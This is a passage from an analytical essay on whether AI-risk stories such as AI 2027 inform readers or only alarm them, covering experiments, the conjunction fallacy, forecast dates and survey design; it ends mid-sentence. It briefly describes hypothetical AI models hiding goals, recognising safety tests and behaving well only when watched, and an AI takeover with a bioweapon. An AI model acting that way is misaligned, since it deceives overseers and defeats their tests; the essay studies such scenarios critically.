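Critics fear that if stories about extinction hold people's attention, the victims of present-day AI will get less of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. By "narratives" they mean competing accounts of what is dangerous about AI, and their participants read headlines, not stories with characters.

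The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All three took place in the first half of 2024.

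Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of AI's immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. A dash means the article gives no result.

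| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the critics predict. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, fits their prediction. People in that experiment who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less.

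Hoes and Gilardi listed 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If all 69 effects were zero, about three or four would still look significant by chance at the 5% level, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 points just missed significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Only the increase of 0.18 points in the first experiment was clearly significant after the adjustment. The evidence for distraction is therefore weak, but the article's title is more confident than its results, which the researchers describe as mixed. Hoes words it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

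Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. A few headlines about extinction were unlikely to change this view. This should reassure critics who fear that one alarming news story will make the public forget about bias and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should be much less reassuring about newspapers, funders and legislators. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an editor has limited space on the front page. If an article about extinction replaces one about a faulty hiring algorithm, the second subject is harmed because readers never see the article about it. The experiments don't test this effect, because Hoes and Gilardi chose what each participant saw. They also showed the headlines only once, whereas a newspaper reader may see hundreds over several years.

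The choices of foundations and legislative committees may likewise depend on what donors, lobbyists and party leaders are talking about, even if the average voter's ratings haven't changed.

It's unclear whether the public warnings of 2023 led governments to act or displaced other concerns, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society.

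Researchers could count articles, grants and hearings on each subject over several years, and check how the counts changed when stories about extinction suddenly became popular. They would need to look at totals as well as shares, because interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT's release. Research on biased algorithms could receive a smaller share of the funding but more money than before.

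## Do detailed scenarios distort judgements of likelihood?

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study read a few headlines and then rated how likely various AI disasters were. *AI 2027* gives readers far more to picture, including a stolen model, a vote on whether to slow down, and a bioweapon. Each of those details could be wrong, so each one makes the whole scenario less likely. If readers respond to the vividness of the story and forget how many things have to happen, they could end up with a less accurate estimate of the danger than they started with, even if every step was reasonable.

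### Why a longer story can seem more likely

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., one of the men in a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer attracted 58% of the students. But every man over 55 who has had a heart attack is also a man who has had a heart attack, so the second answer can't be more probable. For any events A and B,

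$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in a 1983 paper. They suspected that students made this mistake because age helps to explain heart attacks, and an explanation makes an event easier to believe. So they gave other students a version in which Mr F. had the heart attack and another man, Mr G., was over 55. Only 29% made the mistake when there was no causal link between the two facts.

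Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Some students judged how likely it was that a suspect had killed an employee, while others judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The second group ranked their version as more likely, although it rules out every other reason for the killing. Scenarios consist largely of causes and motives, the kind of detail that produces this error.

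Detailed scenarios can distort experts' judgements too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together, so adding an event more than tripled the estimate.

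A fair objection to this test is that no forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted himself. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland and would have raised their estimates if reminded of it. In that case the extra detail pointed out a real route to the outcome, and the estimates made without it were too low. People do make the error on the heart attack question, where both answers are in front of them, but that doesn't show how much of the difference in Istanbul was error.

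The same uncertainty applies to AI. Someone who gives loss of control a 1% chance because he can't think of how it would happen may be right to raise his estimate after reading a scenario. Another reader may raise hers only because the story was easy to picture. If a survey found higher estimates afterwards, researchers couldn't tell from that result which readers had good reason to raise theirs.

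### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. A reader who stops at any step and asks whether it is likely will answer yes. But the chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. Of 100 possible futures, 80 get through the first step, 64 through the second, 33 through the fifth and only 11 through the tenth. The result is sensitive to the starting figure, since steps with a 90% chance would give about 35%, and steps with a 95% chance about 60%. An author who is slightly too confident about every step will be much too confident about the ending.

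Asking readers to count futures might help them avoid judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages in a version of the heart attack question, 65% made this mistake. The figure fell to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55 before considering the combination. A scenario writer could similarly ask readers in how many of 100 futures China steals the model, and in how many of those the company keeps racing. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people who read about AI.

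### Many routes to one outcome

Scenario writers can reply that they don't need the story to come true, only something like it. Suppose there are eight routes by which humans could lose control of AI, no two of which can both happen. In one, a model secretly alters the training of its successor. In another, thieves steal a model and can't contain it. If each of the eight has a 5% chance, the chance of losing control by one of them is

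$$8 \times 0.05 = 0.40$$

If a writer describes only the first route, the story will probably never happen, even though its outcome has a 40% chance. A critic who calls the story unlikely is right, but hasn't shown that the outcome is unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman's paper gives this reply some support. They thought that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities will rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A single scenario could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the likelihood of that particular story and underestimate the likelihood of the whole class of similar disasters.

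In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine. The team therefore tried to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On the question of what goals the AI systems would develop, they listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one in the story. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other goal would have been even less likely, and leaving the goal out would have hidden that question from readers.

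He also explains why choosing the most likely event every time would produce a bad scenario. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely option would describe three years with no extraordinary events, but the chance of that is only $0.97^{36}$, or about one in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, though he admits that each one gives critics something else to call implausible.

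The reply works when the details are interchangeable and someone has honestly estimated how likely the other routes to the outcome are. If the thieves in the story could as easily be criminals as a foreign government, it doesn't matter much which the writer chose. The outcome is then at least as likely as the story, because the other routes can only add to its probability.

Adding up the routes' probabilities fails when the routes depend on the same thing. Suppose the author estimated 5% for each of the eight, assuming that AI would soon automate AI research. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the total drops from 40% to 20%. The sum is even less reliable if the author made up routes five to eight to reach a larger number, or if some of them are the same event in different words. A sceptic can also list routes to a good outcome, such as a treaty, a technical solution or slower progress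 than anyone expected, and their probabilities have to fit into the same 100%.

This defence doesn't work for claims that depend on the particular story, including its dates. If an author recommends guarding data centres because thieves steal a model in chapter four, the reader needs to know how likely that theft is, and the other seven routes don't show that.

The authors had least confidence in the most memorable part of *AI 2027*, human extinction in 2030. In the version where the race continues, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Lifland told AXRP that if a misaligned AI took over, he thinks the chance it would kill all humans is below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. They also gave little thought to why the AI waits until 2030, two years after humans have lost any real chance of stopping it.

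### What imagining does to the person who imagines

Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. He reported in 1978 that those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than the others did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

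Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same in 1982 for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested. In their best-known experiment, they visited householders who would soon be able to buy cable television. Some heard a description of its benefits, and others imagined themselves enjoying them. Later, about 47% of those who had imagined the benefits subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard the description. This is unusually good evidence because people spent their own money. But subscribing to television is easy and pleasant to picture, and each householder could decide whether to do it, whereas no one person decides whether an AI escapes human control.

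Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed that people have to treat an outcome as true for a while in order to imagine or explain it. They interpret what they know to fit that outcome, and they don't fully undo this when they stop. Someone who has spent an evening working out how an AI could deceive its developers may afterwards see every odd chatbot reply as an early sign of deception. Koehler's account would also help explain why people who knew little beforehand became more confident after the one-sided evening at Harvard. He found that the effect shrinks when people also work through an alternative outcome, so an obvious remedy is to ask them to do that.

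### Do several scenarios correct the bias?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, has evidence that the remedy can go wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future, such as Canada breaking up or staying together. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the experts had considered each future in detail, the totals went well above that, because each one had come to seem more likely without the others seeming less so. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than those who saw everything through one big idea.

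This finding is consistent with Koehler's. With only two possible outcomes, it is hard to raise the probability of one without noticing that the other has to fall, but people judging five or six outcomes can raise them all a little without checking that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a reader of four AI scenarios gives them probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These add up to 130%, so she divides each by 1.3 and gets about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. The total is now 100%, but that leaves no room for futures outside the four scenarios. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of something else happening, she should roughly halve all four figures. Writing several scenarios can correct the bias only if someone makes the probabilities add up and includes a probability for everything else. Most published sets of scenarios, such as the OECD's four for 2030, come without probabilities, so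 readers are left to make the error in their own estimates.

*AI 2027* has two endings partly because, Lifland says, the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. For some time they tried to write a good ending in which humanity took much longer to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version in which the politics seemed realistic. In the good ending they published, two or three months are enough, which they all regard as an uncomfortably narrow escape.

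But the two endings share the same story until the vote on whether to slow down. In both, the model is stolen in early 2027 and AI research is automated a few months later, so the reader sees no alternative to either event. The second ending may correct a reader's confidence that everyone dies, but it can't correct her confidence in the dates. If reading the same timeline twice has any effect, it will probably strengthen that confidence.

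Scenarios by other people would have been a better correction, and the authors offered prizes for them. Lifland says the entries disappointed him, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. Most readers therefore saw one detailed scenario and no equally detailed alternative.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single year in which they thought the events were most likely to happen. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the events had a 50% chance of happening, were later. Readers could easily have taken 2027 as the year by which the authors expected the events to happen.

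A mode and a median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 9% to 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 72% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year, and her median is in 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because something can arrive only a little earlier than expected but much later.

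At the launch, Scott Alexander asked in *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". He suggested treating the scenario as one at the 80th percentile for speed, faster than most of the futures the team expected. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because it would have been annoying to change. Lifland confirms that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The work of rewriting a long story later influenced the date in *AI 2040* too.

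People who read only the scenario could miss all this. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". In it they explain that they don't know when AGI will arrive and that 2027 was their mode, not their median.

Their dates were moving in the meantime. The table gives the median dates of the two authors with the longest public records. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026.

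| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

These records offer limited evidence on whether writing the scenario made it seem more likely to its authors. Over the fifteen months they spent writing it, Kokotajlo's median moved a year later, away from the scenario's date, while Lifland's moved seven years towards it. Lifland attributes part of his change to new test results and early versions of the team's forecasting model, and part to spending time around people who expected AGI soon. Imagining 2027 in such detail may also have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from two people without a comparison group.

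The authors shifted their forecasts back to earlier dates in April 2026 because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected, and because METR's newer measurements showed the length of tasks that models could complete doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to lower his estimate of how capable an AI would need to be to replace a company's programmers. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the dates slightly earlier again.

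### How readers took the changes

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their forecast. The Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecast had moved later, but the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new median (the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely). These can differ even within one forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later by two or three years, and Lifland's by about four. Several newspapers had also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo.

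The project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the authors says they wrote to each publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

Other examples are easy to find, but they are anecdotes about individual writers and can't show how common any misreading was. In its headline, the Croatian site Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* says that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind, but nobody dies in 2027 even in the bad ending. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes the authors as "backpedaling". Observer's business article *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment"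 and reported that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

Critics made the same assumption. After *My AI Predictions for 2027* argued that progress would be slower, one of the scenario's authors replied that they all agreed it would take longer than 2027, and asked for the critic's own median estimate.

Lifland told AXRP that the title contributed to this. More people focused on the year than the team had expected, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median. He still thinks that many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon. He may be right, but there seems to be no published survey of what readers understood. A survey would only need to ask readers when the authors expected AGI and how confident they were, and compare the answers with the text.

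### Scoring the first year

The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This estimate combines predictions about test scores, computing power, company finances and how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario had the leading company earning $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario also had models scoring 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but the best real score was 74.5%.

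The total depends on the averaging method. AI Futures Project staff averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged across categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, but seven were about computing power, and the staff consider those less informative. They deserve credit for leading with the lower figure.

In July 2026, with more data, AI Futures Project staff revised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of about 70–90%. At 75%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028, finishing about six months earlier than at 65%.

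The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected things like test scores and data centres. The authors themselves estimated that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. This is a strong objection, because the whole plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, and data centres built on time matter little without that. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, and that revenue is a sign of real usefulness. That is reasonable, but useful products can sell well without speeding up the development of the next model.

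A single figure for pace also misses some ways in which events have departed from the scenario, because it assumes they are following the same path more slowly. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, whereas the AI Futures Project judged that the real American leaders were within two months of each other. A company with such a small lead would find it much harder to slow down for safety, so this error affects the plot's main decision. One reader also asked how anyone could grade the prediction when the project hadn't said which company was ahead.

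The best comparison available for testing whether writing a story made these forecasts worse is a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, in which people predicted figures for 2025 without writing a scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. Respondents also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, a larger error than the scenario's. The questions differed, so the results don't show which group forecast better, but they give no sign that the story format made the near-term numbers less accurate. There is no such comparison for the takeover.

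### "In 2027 after all"

In November 2026 the dates moved sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. This measure had been the furthest behind *AI 2027*, and was now five months ahead of it.

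All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

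The update is a warning about the team's forecasting as well as about AI. Under the most aggressive version of their model less than three months earlier, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had a probability below 4%. They conclude that the model was wrong, rather than that something quite unlikely happened, but they aren't yet sure why. The new evidence is also less solid than the size of the change might suggest. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure for Anthropic's overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the bottom of that range AI would multiply progress by only about 1.2. The team published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

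Their full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This is more confident than the forecasts beneath it, and "after all" suggests that the team had promised 2027 in the original scenario and was right. The team had spent much of the previous year explaining that it had not promised that date.

Some readers seem to have gone further than the authors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the dates should move earlier, but he worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. He gives no count of who is overreacting, so his worry is another anecdote.

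If such a researcher does arrive in 2027, *AI 2027* will have got its most famous detail right. But the theft by China, the AI's hidden goals, the vote and the bioweapon are separate steps with their own probabilities, some of which its authors put at 50% or far lower. Getting the year right would therefore not be enough reason to believe the ending.

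## How to tell whether a story informed people or only alarmed them

Helen and Joe both read a story about an AI model that hides its goals from its developer, and both say afterwards that they are more worried. Helen can explain why the model passed its safety tests and what kind of test might have caught it. Joe now thinks a chatbot that gets a date wrong is probably plotting something. A survey that measures only worry will count the story as a success with both readers.

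To tell whether a story informed people or only alarmed them, an evaluator needs to ask at least one question that a reader will get wrong because they are alarmed. Studies of AI stories rarely include such a question and usually measure something easier.

### What to measure, and what can go wrong

Reach is the easiest outcome to measure. YouTube shows creators how many minutes people spent watching, which is more useful than the number of views. But creators can buy views with advertising, and a person can watch to the end without following the argument. An evaluator can measure absorption with Green and Brock's fifteen questions. But a false story can be as absorbing as a true one, and a plain argument will probably score lower even if it teaches more.

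To measure concern, Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among the matched attendees at the Harvard event, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% agreed afterwards. Because almost everyone already agreed, only the share who agreed strongly could rise much, and it rose from 73% to 85%.

Their probability question had a different problem. Its middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a move from 39% to 41% counted as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. Attendees whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of greater clarity. But a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident in something false, so an evaluator who measures confidence should also ask questions that have right answers.

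The best way to measure understanding is with multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers are common misconceptions, like those in the Force Concept Inventory, a well-known physics test. AI risk doesn't seem to have an equivalent, but one would be easy to start. A question might ask what we learn if a model passes every safety test. One wrong answer would be that the model is safe. Another would be that it must be hiding something, which a reader whom the story only alarmed would probably choose. The right answer is that passing is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. The questions should describe new situations, because readers may recognise the story's wording without understanding it.

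An evaluator could also show people ten short reports about AI models and ask which ones suggest that a model is hiding its goals. In five, the model behaves better when it has signs that someone is watching. In the other five, it makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose Helen picks four of the suspicious reports and one ordinary mistake, while Joe picks all ten. Subtracting the share of false alarms from the share of correct answers gives

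$$\text{Helen: } \frac{4}{5} - \frac{1}{5} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{Joe: } \frac{5}{5} - \frac{5}{5} = 0$$

Joe spotted every real warning sign, but only because he suspects everything.

For calibration, forecasters often use the Brier score. They take the gap between each probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and average the squares:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

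Lower Brier scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.64 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. The score rewards knowing which events will happen as well as matching confidence to accuracy. Nobody can score an estimate of extinction this way, so an evaluator has to ask about AI events whose outcomes will be known within a few months. In an eventful year, a frightened reader who gives everything a high probability may look like an excellent forecaster, so the list of events should include some alarming ones that experts consider unlikely.

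*The As-If Machine* measured support for satellite security with seven sliders from 0 to 100. Sliders pick up small differences, but they let people support everything. Helen and Joe might both give 90 to compulsory safety tests, but Joe might also give 90 to a ban on robots with human faces, which would have done nothing about the model in the story. Including a useless policy like this would help tell them apart, as would asking people to divide a fixed budget among the policies.

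Petitions and donations, which Tappin and Powdthavee and colleagues used, measure behaviour better than promises do, but they don't measure understanding. Joe may well sign a petition before Helen does. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers can survey the same people again, as Howell did with viewers of a climate film. The people who answer the second survey may be those who cared most, so researchers should check that about the same share of each group answers it.

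### Three minutes and 79%

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports the results of a pilot study. After an average of three minutes, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. He concludes that influencing what people think about these risks is "highly tractable".

Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, 25 to each. One text reported experts' worries, and another explained how an AI might follow its goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The last was a story in which humans gradually lose control. Participants then answered one question about whether the reading had affected their concern and another about whether it had affected their views on regulation.

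Some participants may have used the first question to say that they were worried about AI, whether or not the text had changed their views. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show how misleading such answers can be. They told people about a sexual harassment allegation against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician, and 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him. But a comparison with people who hadn't read about the allegation showed that it had made almost no difference to Democrats' support. They had apparently used the question to say that they didn't like him. Among Republicans, the allegation lowered support by about two points on a seven-point scale, although most of them said it had no effect on them.

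In Graham and Coppock's experiments, letting people state their opinion first reduced reports of change by 10 percentage points. They recommend asking people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have had without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of this method on a new variant of COVID-19. When the company asked directly about change, 39% said the variant had made them more concerned, but with the two-part method the figure was 17%. Wilson's 79% also came from the less reliable direct question, though it might not fall by as much.

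The answer options were also lopsided. Participants could say that they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone who chose at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random answers would average

$$\frac{-1+0+1+2+3}{5} = 1$$

The actual average was 1.5. Most participants probably did not answer at random, but an average above zero is much less impressive on a scale like this.

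A demand effect is likely too, since everyone read a warning and then answered a question about whether it had worked. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had heard him talk about AI risk for months, and he says some may have listened out of politeness. But they can't explain most of the result. Even if all twenty said they were more concerned, so did 59 of the other 80 (74%).

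Wilson also misreads one of his statistics. He reports an effect size, Cohen's *f*, of 0.228 and takes it to mean that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. But this figure measures how much the average answers differed between the four texts. It would have been zero if all four had greatly alarmed readers by the same amount.

The comparison between the texts is the pilot's only real experiment. The story's readers scored highest for concern, averaging 1.88, compared with 1.24 to 1.52 for the other texts. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but with 25 readers per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more. The gap between the story and the explanation of literal goals was about 0.6 SD. People spent over four minutes on the story, compared with about a minute and a half on the experts' views, so its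 length might have mattered as much as its plot.

Wilson calls the small sample the study's main limitation. The questions were a bigger problem, because asking them of 10,000 people would only have measured the answers more precisely. The pilot leaves open whether the texts taught people something true, frightened them, reminded them of an old worry or prompted a polite answer. Wilson deserves credit for publishing the full texts, the questions and the results that weren't significant, which lets anyone check his reasoning. He told a commenter on his post that he had no plans for a follow-up study and was running workshops for the public instead.

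### Minutes per dollar

Someone who funds videos about AI risk has to choose between creators, usually without any experiment. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, offer a way to compare them. They start with the minutes people spent watching and multiply them by three weights:

$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

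$Q_a$ is the value of the audience. An average person counts as 1, and an audience of only the American president might count as a billion. $Q_f$ measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the evaluator agrees with the message. Dividing the result by the cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work, gives adjusted minutes per dollar.

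Abramovitch and Austin estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, a figure tripled because the audience is mostly American.

The argument in the comments shows how much depends on the weights. Michael, who runs a channel called The Inside View, pointed out that Abramovitch had underestimated the viewing time of his TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. The correct figure was 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. Viewing data can settle a disagreement like that. But Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1, and Michael thought they deserved 1.0:

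$$160 \times 0.1 = 16 \qquad\qquad 160 \times 1.0 = 160$$

The clips do worse than the Super Bowl advertisement with Abramovitch's weight, but are among the good channels with Michael's. Michael first proposed 2.0, then halved it after a reader questioned it and he compared it with the weights for other channels. He has an interest in the result, but nobody had measured anything that would show which weight was right.

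The audience weights have a similar weakness. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and the audience of another channel, Rational Animations, a 4, partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and they all thought of Miles first. He found most of them at a San Francisco venue and a weekly social event, and he accepts that this favours people already close to the field. Miles may have led several people into AI safety careers, as Abramovitch reports, but a funder can't judge from that how valuable his average viewer is.

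A commenter on Austin and Abramovitch's site suggested using Anthropic's videos as the standard instead of Miles's. If evaluators were consistent, this would multiply every channel's score by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same, but the comparison with advertisements would change.

$Q_f$ is the most important weight for judging whether viewers learned something. Abramovitch set it by watching videos and discussing them with others, so it reflects what he thought viewers would take in. A gripping video with a false explanation could score very well if the evaluator didn't notice the mistake. Funders could instead randomly choose some people to watch a video, test their understanding against that of people who hadn't watched it, and base the weight on the difference. Abramovitch and Austin publish their spreadsheet so that others can enter their own weights, and they say their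 estimate shouldn't cause large changes in funding.

### A trial that could separate the two

*The As-If Machine* is a good model for a trial of AI stories. Its researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and used two comparison groups. A trial about AI risk would also need a group that reads a plain argument, and would ideally have five groups.

A trial could compare five groups of readers. The first group reads a story in which a model recognises its safety tests and behaves well until its release. The second reads a plain argument of the same length that makes the same claims. The third reads the story with a probability added at each main turn, given as the number of futures out of 100 in which events would go that way. The fourth reads a false story, and the fifth reads something unrelated, such as a history of canals. Several writers should produce versions of each text, because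 otherwise differences between the groups may only reflect how well each writer writes.

The false story keeps the true story's characters, plot and frightening ending. But its engineer discovers that a model can hide its goals only while connected to the internet, so the company could have caught it by disconnecting it. That is false, because a model can run offline and still behave as it learned to in training. All five groups say whether they believe this claim and the true story's claim about tests. If the false story is as convincing as the true one, readers were responding to the form rather than the truth of the claim.

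This would be understandable, since few people could check either claim. Stories might not be the cause, because people may believe whatever researchers give them to read. Having a sixth group read the false claim in a plain argument would show whether a story makes it easier to accept. The researchers would have to correct the false claim as soon as participants finished the first set of questions, and could check three months later whether the correction had lasted.

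All participants answer the questions about understanding, probability, confidence and policy immediately and again after three months. Readers who saw probabilities might repeat them, so the forecasting questions should cover events without figures in the story. Participants also estimate how likely the exact plot is and how likely any loss of control is. Anyone who rates the plot as more likely has committed the conjunction fallacy.

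The table shows how the results might differ from those of the group that read about canals.

| Measure | If the story informed readers | If it only alarmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Could rise or fall | Rises |
| Ordinary mistakes seen as hidden goals | No more than before | More |
| Probabilities of alarming events | Rise mainly for the likelier ones | Rise for all of them |
| Confidence | Rises mainly on correct answers | Rises on wrong answers too |
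| Policy choices | More support for those that address the danger | More support for all, including the useless one |
| After three months | Can still explain the danger | Still worried, or back to normal |

Many readers would probably be partly informed and partly just alarmed. Comparing them with people who read the plain argument instead would show whether they could have learned as much with less false alarm.

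The size of the groups depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

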